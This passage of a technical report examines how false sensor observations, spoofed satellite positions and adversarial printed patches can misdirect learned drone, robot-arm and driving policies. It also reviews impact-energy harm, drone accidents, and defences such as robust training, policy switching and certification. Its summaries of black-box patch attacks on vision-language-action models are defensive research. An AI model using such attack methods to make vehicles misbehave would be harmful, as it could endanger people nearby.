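The closest experiment found for this report used ordinary sensor errors. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying towards a pole 6 m away. They compared a learned policy with FastPlanner, which builds a map from successive images, and Reactive, which chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres using only the latest image. They tested each method in ten flights at each speed with exact depth, and repeated the tests with depth calculated from simulated stereo images.

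| Method | Exact depth | Stereo depth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | No failures up to 7 m/s, 60% success at 10 m/s | Unchanged at lower speeds, 10% drop at 10 m/s |
| FastPlanner | No failures up to 5 m/s | No successes at 5 m/s or above |
| Reactive | No failures up to 5 m/s | 30% drop at 7 m/s |

At 5 m/s, FastPlanner succeeded in every run without stereo errors and failed in every run with them. To filter out false readings, it added an obstacle to the map only after two or three observations, by which time the drone was too close to turn. The learned policy needed no such wait, and it had been trained on depth images with the same kinds of error. The comparison also favoured the policy because FastPlanner's developers had demonstrated their planner only up to 3 m/s.

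The ranking could change under attack. FastPlanner's filter would probably ignore a false obstacle that appeared in a single image, while the learned policy might swerve. If an attacker hid a real obstacle, the filter would add a delay after the attack ended, unless the obstacle was already on the map. The filter would not remove a distance error that lasted through many images. Training on ordinary stereo errors might not protect the policy from an error chosen to defeat it.

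### False satellite positions in four controllers

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) did use deliberate attacks, giving the same types of false sensor data to several controllers in a simulator. The table shows the results for false satellite positions.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, without protection | 0% | 100% |
| Learned policy combined with a conventional controller | 40% | 50% |
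| Learned, trained against an adversary | 82% | 0% |
| ARMOR, learned with information about attacks | 87% | 0% |

All three policies were learned, but the two hardened ones, whose training prepared them for false readings, did far better than the unprotected one. It is therefore hard to predict how a drone with a learned policy will behave under attack without knowing how its developers trained it.

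The table doesn't include a purely conventional controller. Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with such a controller only without an attack, using results from earlier work. The combined controller did better than the unprotected policy, but it is unclear how much its conventional part contributed.

The unprotected policy's results are also hard to interpret. Reaching the goal meant finishing within 5 m of it. Any controller that uses a position with a 6 m error until the drone stops will miss by about 6 m, so a conventional one could also have scored 0%. A drone counted as crashed if it exceeded preset safety bounds, even if it hit nothing. A drone with a conventional controller following the same false position might also exceed those bounds.

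### Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

Han and colleagues tested how well a natural-looking printed picture could make a robot arm take an action the attacker had chosen, such as stopping. In the black-box tests, they could only send the model images and instructions and see its actions. The table gives average attack success rates for OpenVLA, a publicly available model, on four sets of simulated tasks.

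| Picture in the camera's view | Counted as attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% |
| Black-box attack, made with a model trained on real-world data | 79.3% |
| Black-box attack, made with a model trained in simulation | 86.0% |
| White-box attack | 100% |

The score was 23.5% even without a picture, so it evidently includes ordinary failures. The black-box attack raised the score by about 40 to 47 percentage points compared with a harmless picture, which is still a large effect. The attack also worked with printed pictures on a real robot arm.

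As with robot arms, something in the camera's view might change the motion of drones that use similar models, such as the one in *OpenFlyV2*. An attacker may not need the model's parameters, but must be able to query it many times. Buying the same type of drone might make this possible, but seeing one pass overhead would not.

The success rates do not carry over to drones. The real arm had one fixed camera, so the picture stayed in roughly the same place in its view, but it would move around in the view of a drone in flight. The consequences also differ, because a drone commanded to stop may simply hover, while an arm that stops has failed its task.

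### Cars run by vision-language-action models

Tests on cars resemble drone flight more closely because the vehicle's movement changes what it observes next. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two driving models in closed-loop simulation. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72.0% of cases for Alpamayo1 and 48.0% for its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Attacks on the meaning of the model's written reasoning succeeded in 48–62% of cases for Alpamayo1 and 40–44% for Alpamayo1.5. Successful attacks often led to new safety violations, but the success rates do not count collisions.

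These results make it less likely that frequent new observations will always let a vehicle recover. Two related models also differed by 24 percentage points under the same type of attack, so it would be risky to apply either model's result to a drone.

The space around the vehicle also matters. A car in the middle of a lane may have less than a metre to spare on each side, so a small, lasting steering error can soon cause a collision. A drone high above a field has much more room to correct the same error, while one flying between trees may have even less than the car. A drone can also hit something above or below it, and unlike a car, it cannot simply stop its motors in response to uncertainty.

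Driving research offers a good model for testing drones more fairly. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested several vision-language driving systems under one protocol. All the systems used only cameras and performed the same closed-loop task. The patches were meant to hide pedestrians at a crossing in one scenario and to alter steering on a motorway in the other. A drone version of this test could add a conventional planner and measure collisions.

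The older driving literature cannot fill that gap on its own. According to *AD²* (2026), most attack studies have targeted modular systems, particularly object and lane detection. The detectors in these systems are often learned, and an attack that fools a learned detector shows that learned perception can fail, even if every later component is conventional.

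## How far a hijacked drone would be a weapon

The harm from a collision depends on the drone's weight and speed and on what it strikes, not on whether a network or a conventional planner issued the last command. A kinetic weapon is an object that someone directs at a person or thing to do harm by impact. A drone is hijacked when an outsider controls its course against its operator's wishes. A hijacked drone would be a kinetic weapon only if the outsider could cause a collision of their choosing and the impact did serious harm.

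A drone that carries explosives is not a kinetic weapon in this sense, because the explosion does the harm. A drone that crashes by accident is not one either, even if it injures someone as badly as a weapon would, because nobody chose what it hit. Accident records can therefore show how much harm an impact does, but not whether an attacker could aim a drone at a target.

### Impact energy and injury limits

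The kinetic energy of a drone with mass $m$ and speed $v$ is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 0.25 kg drone at 15 m/s carries about 28 J, and a 4 kg drone at 20 m/s carries 800 J. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking removes it quickly, and even late avoidance can still prevent much of the harm. In the earlier example, the drone that braked half a second late hit the wall at 5.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s, with 30% of its original energy.

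The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) sets two injury limits for drones that fly over people. Under the stricter limit, for Category 2, a drone must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) of energy. For Category 3, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 J), but the rule bars flight over open-air crowds and restricts flight over other people not involved in the flight. The 25 foot-pound limit was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*. Drones that weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (0.25 kg) are exempt from both limits but must have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

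A test standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, offers several ways to check a drone. Under one, the drone's total kinetic energy must not exceed 54 foot-pounds (about 73 J) at any point in its permitted range of flight.

| Drone or limit | Energy |
|---|---|
| Category 2 injury limit | 15 J |
| 0.25 kg drone at 15 m/s | 28 J |
| Category 3 injury limit | 34 J |
| ASTM threshold for the whole drone | 73 J |
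| 4 kg drone at 20 m/s | 800 J |

The injury limits refer to the energy a rigid object transfers to a person, while the other rows give a drone's total energy. The ASTM threshold is higher than both injury limits, presumably because a drone that bends, breaks or glances off a person transfers only part of its energy. The small drone in the table may therefore still meet the 15 J limit. The larger one has about eleven times the energy of the ASTM threshold, and it would reach 34 J at just over 4 m/s, a running pace.

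Energy alone does not predict injury, partly because the force also depends on how far the drone and the body compress. The average force is the absorbed energy divided by that distance. If they absorb 28 J over 1 cm, the average force is 2,800 N, but over 5 cm it is 560 N. This is why a drone that crumples can be safer than a rigid one with the same energy.

Weight matters even at equal energy. The 6.3 kg drone in the pillar flights of Dutta and colleagues carried about 28 J at its top permitted speed of 3 m/s, about the same as the 0.25 kg drone at 15 m/s, but it had five times the momentum. The heavier drone would be more likely to push someone over, while the lighter one might concentrate its impact on a much smaller area. The injury also depends on which part of the body the drone hits and whether its blades are exposed.

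Two of the other ASTM methods therefore assess the forces of an impact, and one of them gives results that engineers can compare with injury measures from car safety. Virginia Tech, which offers a way to test drones against the FAA's limits, tells makers that injury is hard to estimate without testing. It considers light drones that break easily good candidates and drones above 20 pounds (9 kg) poor ones.

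### Accidents that injured a person or hit a structure

None of the accidents described here was an attack. In the most serious one, on 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and descended rapidly during a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, badly injuring him, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

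The board published its final report in September 2026. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the show's flight area was 59 feet (18 m) out of place, which brought the drones closer to the spectators. The pilot had also failed to update the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, and continued the show after losing control of 43 of them. The drone that hit the boy, who needed open-heart surgery, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) when it last recorded its speed.

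At 20 m/s, a drone has about 200 J of kinetic energy per kilogram, so this one would have carried at least 34 J unless it weighed less than 170 g. The accident is strong evidence that a drone can do severe harm without explosives, but not evidence about learned avoidance, because the errors that investigators identified were in how the show was prepared and managed.

A drone that hits a structure can do much less damage. On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the board's factual report, records no injuries and no structural damage to the crane, where an inspection found only paint from the drones. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an MK30 can carry a 5-pound package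 at up to 73 mph. At that speed the package alone would have about 1,200 J of kinetic energy, but the factual report does not give the drones' speed at impact.

Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstructions at about 6:58 that morning. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49, before the midday check. The surroundings had changed since the operator last checked them, whereas an observation perturbation changes the drone's information about its surroundings. The factual report gives no probable cause and does not explain why the drones' sensors failed to prevent the collisions.

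The altitude at which the drones hit the crane is also unclear. The first drone's data ended about 46 m from the crane, at a height of about 200 feet (61 m), but the crane operator estimated that both drones hit between 150 and 165 feet (46–50 m). The estimate or the recorded altitude may have been wrong, or the drone may have descended after the data ended.

Amazon's drones have also hit cables. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing after a delivery, then landed safely. In Huntington Woods, Michigan, in 2026, another lost a propeller on a fibre-optic cable and came down on a neighbour's garage, causing minor damage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt in either accident. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both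 the FAA and the NTSB are investigating the Michigan crash. Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare and says it makes nearly 6,000 flights a day.

These accidents are a poor guide to a collision with a crewed aircraft. The aircraft may contribute most of the closing speed, so the drone's speed and energy are not enough to estimate the damage.

### Two drones that registered a landing in mid-air

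False sensor readings brought down two of Amazon's MK30 drones in December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg account of NTSB documents, traces both crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings made the software treat the drones as having landed, so it stopped the propellers.

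Bloomberg reports that a software update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but *FLYING* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of an NTSB record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Rain is therefore a doubtful explanation for the false readings, but the accounts agree that the drones lost power because of a wrong altitude indication.

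In the accident, the drone fell because the observation placed it on the ground when it was high in the air. An attacker who could produce the same false reading might cause the same fall, but the accident does not show that an outsider could do so. The aircraft was also lost without hitting a target that anyone had chosen. A drone without a learned policy could fail in the same way if it followed a simple rule to stop the motors once it registered a landing.

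According to Bloomberg, the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had. Amazon changed the software after the crashes. DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company now used several sensor inputs "to eliminate the possibility that an errant lidar reading could cause accidents." She declined to explain how. If the claim is correct, an attacker would have to falsify more than the lidar reading to repeat this failure. But a second sensor adds little protection if the same condition or software error affects both sensors.

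### Would an attacker choose to hijack a drone?

Someone who wants to do harm with a drone can fly their own, so hijacking someone else's has to offer some advantage that outweighs the extra difficulty.

Using a hijacked drone might help conceal the attacker. Any identity the drone broadcast would be its own, not the attacker's, so suspicion might fall first on its operator or maker. Investigators might also mistake the attack for a malfunction. This protection may not last, because investigators can often recover a drone's data, as they did in Tolleson. For example, a satellite position that disagrees with the drone's inertial readings could reveal interference with its satellite receiver.

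Being close to the drone also makes it harder for the attacker to hide. In *FlyTrap*, the attacker has to stand in the camera's view. In the simulations by Jung and colleagues, the attacker doesn't have to be in view but still has to track the drone throughout its approach.

In principle, a hijacker also doesn't need to buy a drone. However, an attacker who buys the same model to learn how its software works, as *FlyTrap* suggests, already owns a drone they could fly instead.

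The strongest argument for taking the threat seriously is that one flaw may affect a whole fleet, because a weakness in one aircraft is probably present in all those with identical software. Two drones failed within four minutes of each other in Pendleton, and two hit the same crane in Tolleson. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted in *FLYING*, saw the crane collisions as a sign of a systemic problem.

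Even if many drones share a flaw, an attacker still has to reach each drone's sensors. A printed pattern affects only drones that have it in view. False satellite signals could reach several drones in one area, but each would be in a different place with a different goal, so the same false position would not send them all to the same object. Widespread disruption is therefore more plausible than a series of chosen collisions. A malicious software update could reach an entire fleet at once, but the attacker would have to break into the maker's or operator's systems, which is a different attack from falsifying observations.

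An attacker's greatest difficulty is control. A pilot can steer a drone directly, but someone who falsifies its observations has to rely on how the policy responds to them. Attacks caused collisions in the experiments described earlier, but none clearly made an avoidance policy hit an object that the attacker had picked from several.

Hijacking a drone with false observations therefore looks like a worse way to injure a chosen person than flying one's own drone. It makes more sense for someone who wants to disable the drone, damage its operator's reputation or interrupt a service, because almost any crash would serve those aims. This assessment would change if researchers showed a method that worked reliably from a distance and without detailed knowledge of the drone.

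### Malicious drones and hijacked drones

*Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) surveys how armed groups, criminals and other hostile actors use drones. In 2018, attackers tried and failed to kill Venezuela's president with two drones carrying explosives. In 2020, someone tried unsuccessfully to attack an electrical substation in Pennsylvania with a consumer drone, apparently without relying on the force of impact. As Moreland describes these cases, the attackers used drones under their own control, and none of the three drones was a kinetic weapon.

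By his account, the disruption at Gatwick Airport in December 2018 led to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights over 33 hours, though nobody was injured, and the people responsible were never caught. If he is right, flying one's own drone does not necessarily lead to arrest, so hijacking someone else's may add little concealment.

These cases do not show whether anyone has hijacked a drone to cause a collision. Moreland covers how hostile actors use drones, not how well other people's drones resist interference. Anyone looking for such an attack also has to distinguish between three methods that news reports may all call hacking or hijacking.

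| Method | What the attacker sends or shows | What determines the drone's next movement |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Interference that blocks a radio link or satellite signal | The drone's remaining sensors and its programmed response to the lost signal |
| Radio takeover | Commands that the drone accepts as its operator's | The attacker's commands |
| Observation perturbation | False information about the drone or its surroundings | The drone's own response to that information |

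Jamming can bring a drone down or make it abandon its task, but it does not let the attacker give the drone a false position. A confirmed case of jamming would be evidence that outsiders can disrupt drones, but not that they can steer them into a chosen object. A radio takeover could give an attacker much better control than false observations do. Training the policy to resist false observations would not prevent a takeover, because it would work even if every observation were accurate.

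GNSS spoofing is an observation perturbation, but it is easy to confuse with jamming because both can involve satellite-navigation signals. An incident report that mentions only "GPS interference" could refer to either.

### Protection from a drone that follows someone

*FlyTrap* notes that people being stalked by a drone might also use its method to protect themselves, by capturing the drone, identifying the pilot and recovering flight logs as evidence of what the pilot was doing. Making the tracker lose sight of them would help only temporarily, because the operator could select them on the screen again.

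This would be an awkward form of self-defence, because the person would need a pattern that worked on that particular drone and would have to let the drone come closer. The impact might be fairly mild. A 0.25 kg drone that approached as fast as the Mini 4 Pro did in one of the *FlyTrap* attacks, 5 m/s forward and 2.5 m/s downward, would carry about 4 J of kinetic energy. That is well below the FAA's lower figure of 15 J, though exposed blades could still cut someone.

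Drone makers can use the findings with less risk by adding deliberate false readings to the failures they already test. According to *FLYING*, Amazon simulates obstructed landing zones and fog to improve the MK30's emergency landings. Such tests can also cause accidents. In February 2025, Amazon staff in Pendleton placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to test its emergency landing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the resulting accident as a collision with terrain or an object and lists substantial damage to the aircraft but no injuries.

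A repair that protects a drone from criminals may also take away a stalked person's defence. Adding an independent distance sensor to a tracking drone should stop the umbrella from drawing the drone closer, whether a criminal or a stalked person is holding the umbrella.

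## Training and certifying policies against false observations

Unlike an extra sensor, training the policy to cope with false observations adds no weight or cost to the drone. The obvious method, attacking the policy while it learns, often makes the policy worse.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested training with false observations on simulated walking robots and the video game Pong. With ordinary training, the one-legged robot Hopper earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest attack. When the researchers falsified the observations in half of the training steps, Hopper earned only 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest. In Pong, the same kind of training lowered the score without an attack from 21 to about 10, and the score under attack stayed at −21, the lowest possible. One likely reason is that early in training, a bad result may come from either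 a poor command or a false observation, and the learning process does not separate the two.

### Penalising changes of command

The researchers' alternative was to train on true observations and add a penalty for sensitivity. It builds on their bound, by which an attacker can take little reward from a policy whose commands hardly change within the perturbation set. For each true state $s$ in the training data, the method takes three steps:

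1. Find the false state in $B(s)$ that changes the command most.
2. Measure that change.
3. Adjust the network to earn more reward and to make the change smaller.

For a policy that gives one command per observation, the objective is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_\theta(\hat{s})\rVert$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much reward the designers will give up for steadier commands. If the policy draws its commands from a bell curve, the penalty measures how far a false state moves the curve's centre, relative to its width. If the network scores each possible action, as in Atari games, the penalty applies when a false state brings another action's score close to or above the score of the action that is best in the true state.

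Finding the worst false state exactly is impractical for a large network. The researchers either searched for it, which may miss the worst case, or calculated an upper limit on the change, which covers the worst case but may overstate the change. Under the strongest attack, Hopper earned 1,403 with the search and 1,224 with the upper limit, both well above 734. Neither version lost reward without an attack, and both kept the perfect score of 21 in Pong.

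The penalty can still do harm if the perturbation set is large. Suppose the braking drone's policy sets a speed for each observed distance, the attacker can change that distance by up to 5 m, and training limits the change in commanded speed within any 5 m to 1 m/s. Slowing from 10 m/s to a stop then takes ten 5 m stretches, so the drone has to start slowing 50 m from every wall. If training allowed no change in speed, false distances would have no effect, but the drone would never slow down and would hit the wall even without an attack.

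The actual penalty balances steadiness against reward instead of setting a strict limit, but giving it too much weight has a similar effect. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, $\kappa$, for Hopper, and its reward without an attack fell to 1,436 at the highest setting.

### Training against a learned attacker

A policy can give steady commands and still leave too little margin for error. To teach it better tactics, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker network and the policy in turn:

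1. Hold the attacker fixed, and let the policy practise with the false observations it produces.
2. Hold the policy fixed, and train the attacker to reduce the policy's reward.
3. Repeat both steps.

With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the attacker's, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\,\min_\phi\; J(\theta,\phi)$$

The earlier failure came from weaker attacks, which did not learn from the policy's responses. Here the attacker improves as the policy does. The researchers also gave some policies a memory, because earlier observations and commands can help determine the true state when the latest observation is unreliable.

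The table gives average rewards without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Penalty | Learned attacker, with memory | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
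| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots. The penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's reward without an attack, and the combination avoided most of that loss. Memory by itself did not help. Ant and HalfCheetah policies with memory but ordinary training still earned negative rewards under attack.

This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness, which matters because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between training runs. But even the combined method left Hopper with little more than half of its reward under attack. The attacks also stayed within the error size limits used in training, so the results do not show what larger errors would do.

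### Raising the attack strength in stages

Panda and colleagues applied a different method, curriculum adaptation, to a simulated drone. They started with a policy that had already learned to fly while an adversary controlled 10% of each command. They then trained it on increasingly strong false observations, trying to keep the errors of its value network consistent from one stage to the next.

A value network predicts how much reward the rest of the flight will bring. After each step, training compares this prediction with the reward received plus a new prediction:

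$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 50 points, and the drone then earns 1 point and the new prediction is 45. Ignoring the discount factor, the error is 1 + 45 − 50 = −4, so the flight is going worse than predicted. At every stage, the method takes these steps:

1. Falsify the observations at the current strength.
2. Collect the value network's errors, and compare them with those from the previous stage.
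3. Adjust the value network to make the two sets of errors more alike, and use it to update the policy.
4. Increase the strength and start again.

To compare two equally large sets, the method sorts each from smallest to largest and averages the differences between matching entries:

$$W_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\delta^{\text{old}}_{(i)}-\delta^{\text{new}}_{(i)}\bigr|$$

If the errors are 1, 2 and 4 in the old set and 5, 1 and 2 in the new one, the sorted lists differ only in the last place, by 1, so $W_1$ is 1/3.

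This comparison does not account for which situation produced each error. A value network could overestimate a dangerous approach and underestimate a safe one, and still produce the right overall spread of errors. In practice, the method compares squared errors, so it also does not distinguish flights that went better than predicted from those that went worse. The researchers used no other training loss to keep the value network accurate during these stages. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly its test results.

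Under the constant position error, the drone reached its goal in 99–100% of flights with the new policy at every density of air traffic, compared with 20–24% for the best of four existing hardened policies. Each setting was tested with 100 flights. In the obstacle-luring attack, the new policy received the most reward, and its median number of steps was up to about 22% lower than that of the best hardened alternative.

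The new policy also had the smallest gap between observed and true clearance in that attack. Panda and colleagues conclude that the policy represents the risk more accurately internally. But the policy could not correct the false position. The attack activated only near obstacles, so a more likely explanation is that the drone took a path where the attack had less effect.

### Why the ordinary policy beat the hardened ones

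The ordinary policy, with no special training, reached its goal more often than the best of the four hardened policies. Panda and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not necessarily carry over to another. Their choice of policies supports this, because two of the four had trained against an adversary that interfered with commands, and nothing in that training resembled a false position.

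A third policy was trained with the penalty on changes of command, which was designed for false observations. Its perturbation set let each number in the observation change by up to 4. The drone's flight was about 13 units long, and its protective radius was 1.5 units. If the 4 was in the same units, training discouraged the policy from responding differently to an aircraft 2 units away and one 6 units away. This is the same problem as with the drone that starts slowing 50 m from the wall. Such a policy could fly badly even if every observation were true. Running the same flights without an attack would show whether it did.

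The new policy's advantage may also come partly from extra training. The paper's appendix reports 40 training episodes for the penalty method in one place and 100 in another. The new policy started from a policy that could already fly and then went through nine stages of adaptation. The full run continued to a 13th stage and took about 2.35 hours.

The final test was also not entirely new to the method, because the researchers had already compared policies from three stages under a constant position error and kept the one with the best record of avoiding conflicts. All three had a similar average number of conflicts, so this choice probably explains little of the gap between 24% and 99%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers leave testing independently trained policies to future work. Without those tests, we can't tell whether a second training run would produce a policy as good,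 even though a hundred flights can measure a single policy quite well.

The simulator may also have made the task easier than it would be on a real drone. In its flight model, an equation pulls the drone towards the goal and pushes it away from obstacles, and the policy only adjusts these two effects and the direction of travel. If the equation kept using the true position during the attack, the drone could reach its goal even with a policy that largely ignored the false position. On a real drone, the equation would have to use the estimator's position, which would also be false.

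The comparison is therefore weak evidence that curriculum adaptation would protect a real drone from a false position, but better evidence that a hardened policy can fail badly outside the conditions its training was designed for. Developers should test such a policy against errors the drone's sensors could produce, and compare it with an ordinary policy.

### Switching between several policies

If no single policy works against every attack, a drone could switch between several. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained a set of policies, each with a different amount of adversarial interference in its commands, and added an ordinary policy to the set.

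The method prefers the policy whose predicted values change least under attack. If $d_k$ is the shift in the predictions of policy $k$, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in the set, the policy's chance of scoring a success is proportional to

$$p_k=\frac{d_{\min}}{d_k}$$

Shifts of 2, 4 and 8 would give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The method keeps a record of successes and failures for each policy, draws a plausible success rate at random from each record, and uses the policy with the highest draw. The success rate of a policy with few trials is uncertain, so the policy occasionally gets a high draw and is tried again. The method also gives old results less weight, so it can switch policies when the attack changes.

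The researchers trained the policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four. Under two kinds of attack, including spoofing, switching produced shorter paths and a higher share of conflict-free flights than existing hardened policies did. The share of conflict-free flights is a more relevant measure of safety than the share that reach the goal in time.

The method would be hard to use on a real drone for two reasons. It measures the shift by comparing predictions for true and false observations, but a drone under attack has only the false ones. A small shift also does not prove that a policy flies well. A value network that predicted 50 points in every situation would have no shift and would get the best score, however badly its policy flew.

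Panda and Guo call their system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack. Switching between policies can improve a drone's performance while the method is still finding the best one for the attack. Once it has found that policy, performance cannot improve without further training. The paper's theorem that expected reward keeps rising in the long run therefore cannot hold for a fixed set of policies and a steady attack.

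### Inferring the true state from past readings

A drone's earlier sensor readings may show that its latest one is false. ARMOR, a method by Dash and colleagues, relies on this and trains in two stages. First, a teacher network in the simulator combines sensor data with information about the attack that a real drone would not have. It produces a short numerical description of the drone's physical state, and the policy learns to fly from that description. Then a student network learns to reproduce this description from past and present sensor readings alone, and it replaces the teacher in flight.

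In the comparison of controllers under false satellite positions, ARMOR did only slightly better than a policy trained against an adversary, so its main advantage may be that it needs no repeated rounds of training against an attacker. Both did far better than the unprotected policy, which suggests that training can make a large difference when its simulated attacks resemble those in the test.

A history of observations helps only if it contains a sign of the attack. Suppose the braking drone is 20 m from the wall and flying at 10 m/s. A twelfth of a second later, it should observe about 19.2 m. If an attacker adds 5 m at that moment, the reading jumps to 24.2 m, which is impossible for a drone flying towards a wall. But if the attacker has added 5 m since the start of the flight, the readings fall at the right rate and are identical to the true readings of a drone 5 m further back, so no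 network could tell the two situations apart from distance readings alone.

A second sensor might supply the missing information. Without one, the student can only estimate from its training which situation is more likely. If training contained mostly sudden attacks, the student may have learned to treat any smooth series of readings as true.

### Choosing the best worst case

Tests can show that known attacks fail, but a robustness certificate has to cover every observation in the perturbation set. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness in Pong. One of their penalised policies kept its perfect score under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions by proving that every permitted false image would leave the action unchanged. The policy may still have been safe, since a failed proof does not mean that a successful attack exists.

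A drone also needs more than a warning that its decision is uncertain, because it still has to do something. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a certificate to choose the action. Their method works on top of a trained network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each available action:

1. Take the observation $o$ and the set $B(o)$ of true states that could lie behind it.
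2. For each action, calculate a value that the network's estimate cannot fall below anywhere in that set.
3. Take the action for which this lower limit is highest.

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q_l(o,a),\qquad Q_l(o,a)\le\min_{s\in B(o)}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the braking drone observes a wall at 15 m, and the reading may be wrong by up to 5 m either way. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Wall at 20 m | Wall at 15 m | Wall at 10 m | Worst case |
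|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Brake | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

A policy that treats the reading as correct keeps flying, because 10 is more than 6. The worst-case rule brakes, because the wall may be only 10 m away and the drone needs all of that distance to stop. In practice, the drone would have to brake about 0.8 m earlier to allow for the distance it covers between readings.

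As before, braking at an observed 15 m leaves the drone 5 m short of the wall when the reading is accurate. An attacker who understates the distance by 5 m can make the drone stop 10 m short. The rule prevents a collision but makes it easier to stop the drone from completing its task.

Engineers could get a similar result in this example by treating the wall as 5 m thicker. The two approaches differ when an obstacle moves. According to Everett and colleagues, the value of an action can reflect how a moving obstacle will behave, such as whether it will cooperate in avoiding a collision. The method also allows a different error limit for each input, which suits a drone better than a single limit. A designer could allow several metres of error in a position from satellite navigation and none in a sensor that an attacker cannot reach.

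The researchers reported greater robustness to noise and attacks in a pole-balancing task, Pong and simulated pedestrian avoidance, which is the closest of the three to drone flight. The basic method chooses from a fixed list of actions, whereas the policy in the pillar flights set speeds and a rate of turn on continuous scales. The paper also describes an extension of the method to other kinds of policy.

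### What a certificate covers

The lower limit applies to the network's estimate of an action's value, not to the true value. If the network has never learned to recognise thin cables, it may give a high value to flying into one. The drone could then hit the cable even though the certificate is mathematically correct.

The estimate also assumes that later observations will be accurate, which they will not be in a sustained attack. Everett and colleagues describe their use of a value network as a first step towards certifying systems whose actions affect what they observe next. Certifying each decision separately is therefore weaker than proving that the whole flight will be free of collisions.

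Panda and colleagues also offer what they call a certificate, a limit on how much the new policy's average reward can change if the value network's errors under an unfamiliar attack stay close to those from the last stage of training. This condition depends on the attack, so nobody can check it for an attack they have not seen. The limit applies to average reward and not to every observation in a perturbation set, so it is not a robustness certificate in the sense used here. One step of the proof also relies on approximations. The result gives a reason why protection might carry over to new attacks, but it does not guarantee that a drone will avoid a collision.

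Camera images make certification much harder. Finding the exact worst case for a network can take far too long for a drone in flight, so Everett and colleagues calculate a looser limit that is quicker to find. For example, suppose a network subtracts a sensor reading from itself. The answer is always 0, but a method that uses only the range of each number, 0 to 1, gives a range of −1 to 1 for the answer. Everett and colleagues' method tracks more than simple ranges, but some of this looseness remains and can build up from layer to layer. If it grows too large, every action appears to risk a disaster, and the lower limits no longer help the drone choose between actions.

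Speed is also a problem. The technique that Everett and colleagues extended takes under 200 milliseconds per image to check a network that reads handwritten digits. Those images have only 784 pixels. The depth image in the pillar flights had 20,736 values, and the drone had 83 milliseconds for each command. Newer methods and faster computers should help, but because of this gap, a result for a few position readings does not easily extend to a camera.

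Even a perfect calculation covers only the errors its designers allowed for, and an attacker who knows that limit will try to exceed it. If the attacker overstates the distance by 6 m instead of 5 m, the drone is only 9 m from the wall when it observes 15 m and brakes, so it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.

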